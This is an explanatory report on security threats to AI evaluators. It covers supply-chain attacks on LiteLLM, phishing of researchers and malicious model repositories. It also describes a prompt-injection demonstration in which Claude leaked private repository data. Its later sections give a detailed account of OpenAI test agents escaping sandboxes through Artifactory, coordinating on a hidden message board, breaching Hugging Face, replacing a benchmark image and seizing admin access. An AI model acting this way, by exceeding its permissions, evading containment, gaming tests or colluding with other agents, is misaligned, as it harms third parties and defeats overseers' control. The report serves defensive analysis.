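The October attack is more worrying for evaluators than the March one because the attacker was interested in AI models. The March malware took whatever it could find, and a Telegram user who claimed to lead TeamPCP, the group behind it, said the group was still sorting through an "astronomical" number of credentials. In October, the attacker looked for model access, first inside LiteLLM and then in its users' cloud accounts. A key to an unreleased model with reduced safeguards would have stood out in such a search.

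### Release protections that worked and still failed

After the March attack, LiteLLM set out to separate the steps of its pipeline and replace its long-lived publishing credentials. It also adopted Trusted Publishing, a PyPI feature that accepts releases from a project's approved pipeline, so the project no longer needs a stored token that a thief could use from anywhere. FutureSearch argued that this would have prevented the March attack, which is plausible because the attackers had bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process and uploaded their versions directly.

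In October the attacker controlled the release process. LiteLLM's pipeline ["built, signed and published"] the malicious version, according to the company's later review by Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer.

The signature therefore showed only that the release had come from LiteLLM's pipeline. Signatures had falsely reassured SolarWinds' customers in the same way in 2020.

Another protection did stop the attacker for a while. LiteLLM kept the code that controls its releases in a repository with strict rules about who could approve a change. The attacker tried to make that code fetch the package from somewhere else, but couldn't get approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the rules off. This was possible because LiteLLM's design let the owner overrule the rules, and an experimental tool had the owner's token.

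The last barrier was a requirement for two approvals. Normally an authorised engineer had to start a release, and an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish more often, allowing any two engineers to release a new version together. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

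Before it was relaxed, the rule required someone to press a button in an office, which a remote attacker could not do. But Jensen and Wang point out that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed that requirement anyway. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens because this would look more normal in the records. Keeping the stricter rule might have forced the attacker to do something more conspicuous, though it is hard to know whether anyone would have seen it in time.

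An outside audit didn't reveal the problem either, or at least didn't lead anyone to fix it. The master key had been exposed for more than three months by 8 September, when LiteLLM announced that its updated SOC 2 Type 2 report was available. Such a report gives an auditor's opinion on whether a company's security controls worked over a period of months.

Both LiteLLM compromises began with a known credential leak. Aqua knew in late February that it had lost credentials, and LiteLLM knew in May that it had published a key, but each left at least one credential working. Better release protections would have helped with some of what followed, but revoking those credentials in time would have blocked the route the attackers used.

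### Who has confirmed being a victim?

None of the publicly confirmed victims of these attacks is an AI evaluator or red-team supplier. The key theft at METR, also in March, had no known connection with Trivy or LiteLLM.

Mercor is the confirmed victim whose work is closest to evaluation. The company, valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Fortune (2026) reported that its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* reported that Mercor confirmed a security incident linked to the March compromise of LiteLLM and described itself as one of thousands of companies affected.

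It is less clear what the attackers took from Mercor. Fortune described unconfirmed reports that they had obtained customers' datasets and information about secret AI projects. Among those customers, Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Those investigations don't establish that either company lost anything.

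Like an outside evaluator, Mercor worked for several competing AI companies at once, and a flaw in a free package left all of them unsure whether their secrets were safe. In the same situation, an evaluator's customers would probably cut off its access while they investigated, which might stop most of a small non-profit's work.

FutureSearch also confirmed that the March malware ran on one of its machines, though it found no sign that the infection had spread to its servers. In May, attackers published malware under Mistral AI's name. This alone doesn't show that they reached the company's models or internal systems.

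When Martin wrote, five days after the October attack, no victims had been confirmed among LiteLLM's users. Australian police have charged two men they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP, which researchers link to the March attack. LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker.

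## How do attackers target individual researchers?

The attackers who compromised LiteLLM took secrets from whoever installed it. Other attackers choose a specific person, find out what she works on, and write to her about it. Most of the public evidence concerns security researchers, AI policy experts and maintainers of popular packages. Much less is public about attacks on people who test AI models, so the case for treating them as targets depends partly on how closely they resemble these groups.

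### False colleagues

In January 2021, Google's threat analysts warned people who search for software flaws about a campaign targeting them. Weidemann (2021), in *New campaign targeting security researchers*, attributed it to a government-backed North Korean group.

The group had invented several researchers and given them Twitter accounts, which reposted one another, and a blog that analysed publicly known flaws. Some real researchers wrote guest posts for the blog without knowing who ran it. On 14 January the group posted a video of what it said was a working attack on Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. When viewers noticed that the video was fake, another of the group's accounts insisted it was real.

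After some conversation, the group would ask a researcher to collaborate on studying a flaw. If she agreed, it sent her a programming project containing code to exploit the flaw, along with malware that would run when she built the project.

Google knew of several researchers whose computers became infected soon after they followed a link to the group's blog. Their copies of Windows 10 and Chrome were fully up to date, and Google did not know how the malware had got in, although in 2023 it said the group had used zero-days. Weidemann did not report how many victims there were, how many people had opened the project file, or what the attackers wanted. People who search for flaws often know of some that nobody has fixed, so the attackers may have hoped to steal that information.

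Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) described a second campaign, which Google thought was likely by the same group because the methods were similar. The attackers contacted researchers on X, then moved to an encrypted messaging app. In one case they talked with a researcher for months about shared interests. After building a relationship with a target, they sent a file that exploited at least one zero-day in a popular program. The program's maker released a fix on 12 September 2023, so until then even a researcher who installed every update would have been exposed. Google again did not say how many victims there were.

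AI evaluators would find it hard to recognise an attacker who sends a few messages about a shared interest, then proposes working together and sends a file, because a lot of genuine research begins the same way. The false contributor to XZ Utils spent more than two years earning trust, and a government-funded group could presumably afford to do the same with an evaluator.

Attackers also use conferences as a pretext for their messages. *Def Con Attendees Targeted by Persistent Phishing Campaign* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a researcher at the security company Huntress described an elaborate phishing campaign that followed Def Con, a large hacking conference. Phishing means sending messages that trick people into giving up a password or opening malware.

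### Malware in research code

Attackers can also publish something useful and wait for researchers to download it. In its 2023 warning, Google described a free Windows program that fetched debugging symbols, labels that help researchers understand how a finished program works. The program, published on GitHub in September 2022 and updated several times, appeared to work, but it could also download and run any code the attackers chose. Google advised anyone who had run it to take precautions, which would probably include reinstalling the operating system. Google called the program a "potential" second route of infection and did not report that anyone had lost data through it.

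In December 2024, the monitoring company Datadog described another campaign, in which attackers posted many supposed proofs of concept (code that demonstrates a software flaw) on GitHub and hid malware in them. The attackers stole server keys and Amazon cloud keys from hundreds of people. Datadog believed the victims included red teamers and security researchers as well as criminals.

News coverage of that campaign often led with a much larger figure of more than 390,000 stolen credentials, apparently for WordPress websites. That figure counts passwords rather than people, and most of the people who lost them were probably not researchers. The attackers got the passwords through a tampered tool for checking whether WordPress logins worked, and Datadog judged that the tool's users had probably obtained them illegally.

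Red teams are unusually exposed to this trick because running other people's attack code is part of their job. Antivirus software tends to flag such code even when it does only what its author says, so a red teamer may get used to ignoring the warnings. AI evaluators similarly download collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, along with benchmark tasks that include deliberately vulnerable programs, often from authors they have never met.

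### Phishing aimed at AI experts

In May 2024 the email security company Proofpoint saw a campaign against Americans working on AI. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help with errors, and attached a file containing malware that would have given the sender control of the recipient's computer. According to Proofpoint's *Security Brief*, the campaign appeared to target fewer than ten people, all with a direct connection to one leading American AI organisation.

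That organisation was OpenAI, whose *SweetSpecter* (2024) confirmed that the emails were sent to the work and personal accounts of some employees. The company's security systems kept the emails out of the work inboxes. OpenAI did not report what happened to those sent to personal accounts, which an employer normally cannot filter.

OpenAI also found ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the attackers. Their users had asked, for example, for variations on a job recruitment message and for topics that would interest government employees. OpenAI judged that the group could have got the same help from public sources.

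Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, partly because of the choice of targets and the sender's interest in reaching "technical personnel". Traces of Chinese in earlier versions of the malware suggested Chinese-speaking operators, but Proofpoint had no other evidence for this and couldn't tie the campaign to a particular government aim with high confidence. It also noted that on 8 May Reuters had reported American plans to restrict China's access to AI. Proofpoint first saw the malicious file that day, so the news report itself is unlikely to have prompted the attack.

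By 2026, attackers were more interested in AI policy. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) described several phishing campaigns in July 2026 by a group that Proofpoint calls TA419 and considers aligned with China. The attackers posed as prominent economists and AI experts, including Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House's science office. They typically proposed an AI project or collaboration, then led the target to a website that stole passwords. DiMolfetta's *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials* (2026) reported that the attackers also posed as an Anthropic employee and were trying to get into their targets' cloud accounts.

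This campaign was also tiny, involving fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations, according to Proofpoint figures reported in Reuters' *Chinese Hackers Impersonated Ex-US Official to Steal Emails From AI Experts* (2026). Proofpoint would not name the people but said they included experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. Reuters identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The Chinese government has long denied this kind of spying.

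Jones (2026) reports in *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns* that the attackers wanted insight into American strategy and regulation. None of the reports suggests that they were looking for test results or access to models. But some evaluators also advise governments, and their email could be worth reading for the same reasons as Engler's. The false Anthropic employee is a more direct concern, because outside evaluators regularly deal with AI company staff they have never met in person, and a message from a new contact wouldn't seem strange.

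### Approaches to the people who maintain packages

An attacker who deceives one package maintainer may be able to reach everyone who installs the package. Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of Axios, described how this happened to him in March 2026. Axios is a JavaScript package for sending web requests. It is not an AI package, but projects of every kind use it, and Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating* put the downloads of the affected packages at more than 100 million a week.

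*The Axios supply chain attack used individually targeted social engineering* (Willison, 2026) quotes Saayman's account, which shows how much effort the attackers put into deceiving one person. Somebody posing as a company's founder invited him to a workspace on Slack, a team chat service. The workspace carried the company's branding and had channels where supposed colleagues shared the company's posts. Other package maintainers also appeared to be members. The attackers then held a video meeting that seemed to include several people. During the meeting, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date, and he installed the requested software. This was malware that gave the attackers the credentials they needed to publish under his name.

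The attackers first made contact about two weeks before the malicious release of 31 March, according to the project's own review, quoted by Openwall (2026), which runs a mailing list on open-source security. Help Net Security reported that attackers in the same campaign had approached many other maintainers.

On 17 June, an attacker used a maintainer's account to publish malicious versions of packages from Mastra, a free toolkit for building AI agents. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 140 affected packages. It noticed the attack because the project's build pipeline had published every earlier version of the main package, but a person had published the malicious version by hand, using an address at an anonymous email service.

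According to Mastra's later account, as summarised by the security company Penligent, the maintainer was a current employee who received a LinkedIn message from an account the attackers had already taken over. The employee then clicked on a suspicious link during a call. Other security companies described the person as a former contributor, and Mastra counted 116 affected packages, so the details are still uncertain. Mastra also linked the approach to attempts on the maintainers of other well-known projects.

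Microsoft attributed both the Axios and Mastra attacks to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly steals cryptocurrency, and had high confidence in the Mastra attribution. The malware searched browsers for 166 different cryptocurrency wallets. On some machines they considered valuable, the attackers then installed a second backdoor that gave them lasting control.

The attackers therefore probably chose Mastra because it had many users, not because they were interested in AI research. An evaluator who had installed the package would still have faced a state-backed group that could examine her machine more closely.

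AI models may also approach maintainers in this way. In a test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to backdoor a real open-source project and used a fake account to support itself, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

### Malicious models and datasets

Evaluators also download models and datasets, and some of the formats people use to share them can contain code that a computer will run. These files seem less dangerous than programs because a model is mainly a set of numbers and a dataset may be only text.

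The best-known example is pickle, a format for saving data from Python programs. A pickle file stores the steps for rebuilding the saved data, and those steps can include running other code. Opening a malicious file may therefore be enough to infect a computer, and Python's documentation warns users to open only pickle files they trust. Safer formats hold just the numbers and some labels, but a repository that uses them may also contain scripts for loading the model or preparing the dataset, which run with the researcher's permissions.

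In May 2026, attackers put up a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, which imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. They copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, but added an instruction to download the repository and run one of its files, so they didn't need a dangerous file format. On Windows, the file installed a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

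On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository. Its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), said the repository had reached first place on the site's trending list in less than 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. TechRadar's *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* described these downloads as malware distributed to more than 240,000 computers.

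HiddenLayer judged that the repository's 244,000 downloads and its likes were "almost certainly artificially inflated" to make it look popular. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Even a real download would infect a computer only if the victim also ran a file, and the malware failed on Mac and Linux computers. HiddenLayer published no count of infected machines. The true number could be a small fraction of 244,000, but there is no public basis for estimating it.

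The inflated numbers probably helped the attackers, since many people judge an unfamiliar repository by its popularity. An evaluator who picks models to test from a trending list relies on a signal that an attacker can buy or fake.

HiddenLayer traced nearly identical malware to six more repositories, which another account had uploaded on 24 April. Their names suggested versions of popular models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, and one included "uncensored", a common label for models with their safeguards removed. Red teams have good reasons to study such models, and they usually have to get them from strangers because the original developers don't offer them. The attackers may have been targeting only AI hobbyists, but the repositories could have attracted evaluators too.

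### Hostile text and AI assistants

A file that contains no code can still cause harm if an AI assistant reads it. Many researchers use assistants to write code, review changes and search through documents. An assistant receives both the user's request and the document as text, and it can't always distinguish the user's instructions from instructions in the document. An attacker may be able to redirect the assistant by writing instructions into the document, which security researchers call prompt injection.

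The damage hostile text can do depends on the assistant's permissions. A chatbot that can only summarise a page might produce a misleading summary, but a coding assistant on a researcher's laptop can often read her files, run commands and use accounts where she is logged in. The attacker then gets some use of those permissions without learning her password.

In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated the problem by connecting Anthropic's Claude to a GitHub account through a tool that lets an assistant read and change repositories. The account had one public repository and some private ones. The researchers posted a message containing hidden instructions in the public repository, where anyone can file a report, and then asked Claude to look through the open reports.

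Claude read the message and followed it. It opened the private repositories and published details from them in the public one, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad. This was a test account, so nobody lost real data. The connecting tool had worked as designed, and Claude had used only permissions the user had given it. Claude's app could ask the user to approve each action, but Invariant Labs noted that many people choose to approve everything automatically.

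This could easily happen at an evaluator like Larkfield, a fictional company. Suppose a stranger offers Larkfield a new set of test tasks, and an engineer asks her AI assistant to check them for mistakes. If one task description contains instructions for the assistant, and the assistant can read Larkfield's private code, it might follow those instructions and send the stranger the answers to other tests, while the engineer sees only a helpful review.

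Evaluators face an added difficulty because they deliberately work with hostile text. Red teams collect prompts designed to make models misbehave, and test records may be full of them. A model under test can also write text that, intentionally or not, affects the assistant reading its transcript. An assistant that reviews this material shouldn't have permission to do much else. LiteLLM's experiment with coding agents shows how easily permissions grow beyond what a job needs.

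### Has anyone attacked a researcher for testing AI safety?

No public evidence shows that attackers have targeted AI safety evaluators to learn, steal or change their findings. The May 2026 campaign against METR comes closest, but its attackers appeared to want money and perhaps access to frontier models.

If the attackers did want the models, they attacked METR partly because of its work, since METR gets access to models by evaluating them. In that limited sense, there is some evidence that attackers target evaluators for what they do. But an employee at an AI company with the same access would have been just as attractive a target, and nothing public suggests that the attackers cared what METR had concluded about a model's safety.

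The other cases provide weaker support. OpenAI confirmed that the 2024 emails went to its employees, but did not say whether any of them worked on safety. The known targets in 2026 worked on policy. The two North Korean campaigns that Google reported targeted people who look for software flaws, some of whom have skills and habits much like those of an AI red team. But both campaigns took place before outside testing of unreleased models was common. Sapphire Sleet mostly wanted cryptocurrency.

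A lack of public cases is only modest evidence that no such attacks have happened. Both phishing campaigns against AI experts reached fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint, which sees only part of the world's email, kept most targets' names private. People who receive a malicious message rarely find out why the sender picked them, especially if a filter blocks it. An attacker who wanted to alter test results would have more reason than a thief to stay hidden, since the false results would be useful only while people believed them.

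On the other hand, security companies like to publish unusual attacks, and a plot to sabotage AI safety tests would attract a lot of attention. If such attacks were common, one of them would probably have reported a case by now.

Attacks on similar groups are therefore stronger evidence for some threats to evaluators than for others. State-backed attackers have repeatedly spent weeks or months deceiving individual researchers and maintainers, and at least one group has already targeted the staff of a major AI company. An evaluator with access to unreleased models should expect someone to try to deceive her too. No published attack on a researcher yet supports the idea that attackers want to change an evaluator's conclusions.

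## How did models under test compromise OpenAI's evaluation infrastructure?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, broke into Hugging Face's production systems and took control of part of OpenAI's research network. An agent here is one copy of a model working on one task, with tools such as a command line. The agents were trying to pass a test, and no outside attacker took part.

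Most public information about events inside OpenAI comes from the company's own technical report of 26 August. The account of the intrusion has independent support, because Hugging Face described it before knowing whose agents were responsible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also studied the agents for METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group. They looked mainly at 7 to 13 July and did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's network.

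### The test

The agents were working on *ExploitGym*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that measures how well agents can attack software. It contains 898 tasks built from real security flaws (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). There are 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the engine that runs JavaScript in browsers such as Chrome, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. Each task gives the agent a known flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must turn the flaw into a working attack and retrieve a flag it has no permission to read.

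In the published version of the benchmark, a second model then checks that the agent used the flaw it was given. Scores would be much higher without this check. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 through the assigned flaw. Usually the agent had come across an easier flaw nearby. In rarer cases it abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and looked for something else to attack. This happened inside the test environment and harmed nobody, but it showed that capable models would depart from the intended method when it seemed not to work.

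Wang and colleagues also warned that some of the flaws might be impossible to exploit and that not every task had a known solution. Two of the researchers worked at OpenAI, so the company had access to this warning in May.

OpenAI ran the benchmark with reduced safeguards, as is common in security tests. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's normal filters on, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5, 88% of them before the agent took any action.

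Two models took part in the July compromise. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to customers. The other, an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, tens of thousands of agents were launched. Each was supposed to work alone.

### One service that every sandbox could reach

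The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. But an agent doing realistic work often needs to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes contact one internal service, JFrog's Artifactory, which keeps copies of packages and fetches new ones from public registries such as PyPI and npm. The sandboxes could then get packages without contacting those registries themselves, and OpenAI could enforce its rules in one place.

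But Artifactory needed its own internet access to fetch packages, so an agent that found a flaw in Artifactory could use that access even if the wall around the sandbox held. On 9 July, an agent took over the virtual machine that contained its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, and the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

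Artifactory also connected the sandboxes, which shared a single copy of it and, until July, a single credential. Wijk and colleagues understand that Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. An agent could therefore notice traces of other agents' activity and find that it could leave something for them to read.

The isolation depended on Artifactory, a large, complicated program not designed to contain hostile users. OpenAI had tested the sandbox before the incident, but the agents found several zero-days in Artifactory over the following weeks.

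### From a missing file to an outage

The first known sign of trouble was a single file that agents wrote to Artifactory on 20 April. OpenAI appears to have discovered the file's importance much later. When its staff described the events in August at Black Hat, a security conference, they started with a training run in May.

On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to get online through Artifactory, leaving a file there. Four days later, a second agent needed a scientific data file that was missing from its task, and left a note in Artifactory asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board. The shared credential allowed them to write files, so at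 this stage they weren't exploiting any flaw.

By 26 May, agents had found a flaw in Artifactory that let them reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents getting online without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the security response in July did not know about the board or understand its significance.

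OpenAI began training the persistent research model on 11 June. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that the model could benefit from messages that earlier models had left. It was therefore learning to complete tasks in an environment that contained other agents' notes about getting around the restrictions.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym used a zero-day vulnerability in Artifactory to make themselves administrators. They created their own accounts and within days could run commands on the service at any time.

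A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff investigated and correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. They then advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. It was a Saturday, which may have limited who was available to question the advice.

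This was probably the best chance to prevent the breach. Responders knew which test was involved and which service the agents were misusing, and Hugging Face would not lose anything for another two weeks. Perhaps the activity looked like a successful test, since ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software.

The agents kept control of Artifactory for another week, until their heavy use made it fail late on 4 July. This time the responders found the unauthorised accounts. They took Artifactory offline on 5 July and revoked the agents' credentials, then brought up a rebuilt copy early on 6 July. They stopped giving new runs the shared credential, blocked the flaw that had let the agents become administrators, and reported it to JFrog. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes the two companies' work to fix the flaws that OpenAI's models found.

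OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July, believing it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). But the rebuild had fixed only one flaw, though it also happened to erase the board. Every sandbox could still reach Artifactory, which could still reach the internet. The model had also been trained partly in an environment where the board and internet access both worked, which could have led it to look for them again.

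Agents used a different flaw to regain internet access at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service started. By that afternoon they also had a new message board.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Agents stuck on their tasks began to search for outside help. Several worked out that Hugging Face might store material related to the benchmark. On 9 July, one agent found a program that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal had left open to the public for a related benchmark, CyberGym. The agent took control of the program and searched it for solutions. It found none, but agents later used the program as a base for attacks on Hugging Face. Modal said its own platform remained secure.

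On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed in a public dataset, and shared them on the board. Early the next day, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's dataset service to obtain credentials, and by the afternoon they were running commands on its servers. Within 13 hours of their first command, they had expanded their access from a small part of one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

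By 13 July the models had run code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one. They had also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. The internal research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) updated its first announcement to add that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident.

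In July, OpenAI said the agents had gone to Hugging Face for the answers to the test. By late August, it had concluded that most of them already had their flags, which they could work out from the benchmark's published code. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they got the flag as well. Many kept attacking Hugging Face to find a way past this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

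Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself when its security system, which uses a language model to sort through alerts, flagged a suspicious combination of alerts. The company removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to a system of autonomous AI agents but could not identify the model behind it. The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site, or with the software it publishes. This matters because many evaluators download models and test tasks from Hugging Face.

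Hugging Face staff investigating the attack tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. By contrast, OpenAI had turned off its filters for the agents that carried out the attack.

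### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had taken any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with Artifactory. Nothing linked this to Hugging Face at first. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37. By 20 July they had blocked new runs.

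On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered almost by chance that they had been investigating the same incident. Investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted the company to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to its own breach, and the two companies recognised the connection when they compared findings. OpenAI made the connection public the next day.

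OpenAI didn't learn that its own agents had breached Hugging Face until a week after the breach ended, and Hugging Face had caught the intruders first. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, judged the company's monitoring inadequate because it had failed to alert the researchers running the test. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own network.

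### A false copy of a benchmark image

While some agents were looking for a way into Hugging Face, another was attacking the test's own supply chain.

Evaluators often distribute test tasks as ready-to-run container images. OpenAI's systems fetched these images through Artifactory, which stored a copy of each one for later requests. Starting on 9 July, an agent used a zero-day in Artifactory to replace the stored copy of a trusted CyberGym image with an image it controlled. Any system that later requested the trusted image through Artifactory could have received the agent's image instead.

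The agent was only trying to make the machine it was supposed to attack start from the false image, which would have given the agent control of the machine and let it complete the task. But other tests might have requested the image by the same name, and their results would then have depended on a program that a model under test had supplied.

OpenAI confirmed that the replacement had worked but found no evidence that any other workload downloaded or ran the false image. This finding presumably depends on the company's records of what each workload downloaded, and no outside investigator has publicly checked it.

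A model used a trusted name to deliver altered software to the organisation testing it, as people had done to strangers in the supply-chain attacks on SolarWinds and LiteLLM. The model did not need a stolen publishing credential or help from CyberGym's makers, whose original image was not at fault.

On 19 July, an agent also interfered with the test itself by taking control of a live CyberGym challenge and the points through which agents connected to it. Whether scores from a test in this state are reliable is a separate question.

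### Inside OpenAI's research network

The attack that triggered the alarm on 19 July targeted OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI treats it as separate from the Hugging Face breach. On 13 July, agents had used another zero-day in Artifactory to steal the key the service uses to sign login tokens. With this key, they could make themselves administrators at any time.

On 19 July, agents used a recently published flaw in Linux to get out of Artifactory and take control of the machine it ran on. From there they became administrators of a research cluster, a group of connected machines that ran the sandboxes. They also read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials, including credentials for sensors belonging to its security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents used those credentials to interfere with the monitoring.

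The agents read the secrets at 14:43, two hours and forty minutes after the alert, and reached the underlying machine a little over an hour later. Responders didn't begin to stop the runs until 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. Three minutes earlier, an agent had solved a CyberGym challenge in the way the test intended.

A different internal model got in on the same day, during a separate test. It found key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to gain administrator access again. A model could therefore reuse earlier agents' access without discovering a way in itself, so removing the intruders meant deleting whatever they had stored as well as stopping their runs.

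In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six groups of containers that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas in Artifactory that the agents had used for messages, and deleted 22 administrator accounts. They then started to rebuild the whole cluster and eventually removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes.

Switching off the model took longer. By 23 July, staff believed they had shut down everything involving its family of models, but on 29 July they found one more version still running. OpenAI says none of this affected customers' data or its products.

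### Why did the agents do it?

OpenAI's explanation begins with tasks that may have had no solution. When it reviewed its past results, it found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely as a solved one to come up there.

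A stronger model, or one with more time, might still solve some of the 198 unsolved tasks. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after their normal two-hour limit. But the agents often concluded that a task was impossible and looked for another way to pass, so whether it was actually solvable probably made little difference to their behavior.

The imbalance may also partly reflect how long the agents ran. An agent that solves its task stops, whereas one that can't solve it keeps running and has more time to find the board. OpenAI had given the agents very large reasoning budgets, some far beyond what customers can buy, to measure the most they could do. It found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join in. Difficulty and time both seem to have mattered, but the published figures don't separate their effects.

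The difficulty of the tasks only partly explains why an agent would break into another company's servers. OpenAI had also unintentionally trained its models not to report that they couldn't find a solution, which an agent might otherwise have done.

Models of this kind attempt a task many times, and training makes whatever earned a high score more likely in future. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the setup, gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score. In another, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took full control of its machine, changed the time and also received a reward.

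OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The company tries to repair broken training tasks, but acknowledges that it uses too many to be sure of catching every broken one. Each one it misses can teach a model to look for weaknesses in its restrictions when it is blocked.

Third, the agents shared what they found. An agent that discovers a flaw normally loses that knowledge when its run ends, but the message board preserved it, so later agents could start where earlier ones had stopped. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the board in July and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had trained some models to cooperate through an official tool, and it believes this led them to cooperate where they were supposed to work alone.

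Agents also influenced one another's judgement. One recognised that Hugging Face was outside its task and that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems. It paused, but when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, it treated this as permission. Others refused to take part after reading the board, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The model's training had evidently given it some sense of the limits, but with so many agents at work, a few refusals couldn't prevent the attack.

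The agents' initial instructions might also have made a difference, but Forlini noted that OpenAI hasn't published the prompt. After the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with its products' harness and standing instructions, which encourage models to stay within bounds. In preliminary tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

If that result holds up, it weakens the case for running the test as OpenAI did. Filters that block hacking make it impossible to measure hacking ability, but an instruction to leave other people's systems alone needn't hide it, as long as the agent can still attack its assigned target. OpenAI seems to have removed both kinds of protection together.

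### An outlier or a warning?

In its technical report, OpenAI describes the incident as misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario", produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Misaligned means that the models pursued something their developers did not intend. In a summary published the same day, the company calls it a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

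Both descriptions can be true of an accident, but they suggest different remedies. If the combination was rare, removing one part might be enough. OpenAI said in late July that it had found nothing else of comparable severity in its records. Still, its own evidence suggests that the separate parts were fairly common. Agents first misused Artifactory during ordinary training, on tasks such as completing a spreadsheet. In May, agents in an unrelated project used exposed Hugging Face credentials to set up a route to the internet. The impossible tasks came from a public benchmark whose makers had warned about them. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July ran on a different internal model.

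Other companies' experience also counts against treating the incident as an outlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Meta had since disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had recorded 44 cases of leading companies' agents defying users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results. Most of these cases were presumably much smaller, so they show that the behaviour is widespread but not that breaches on this scale are common.

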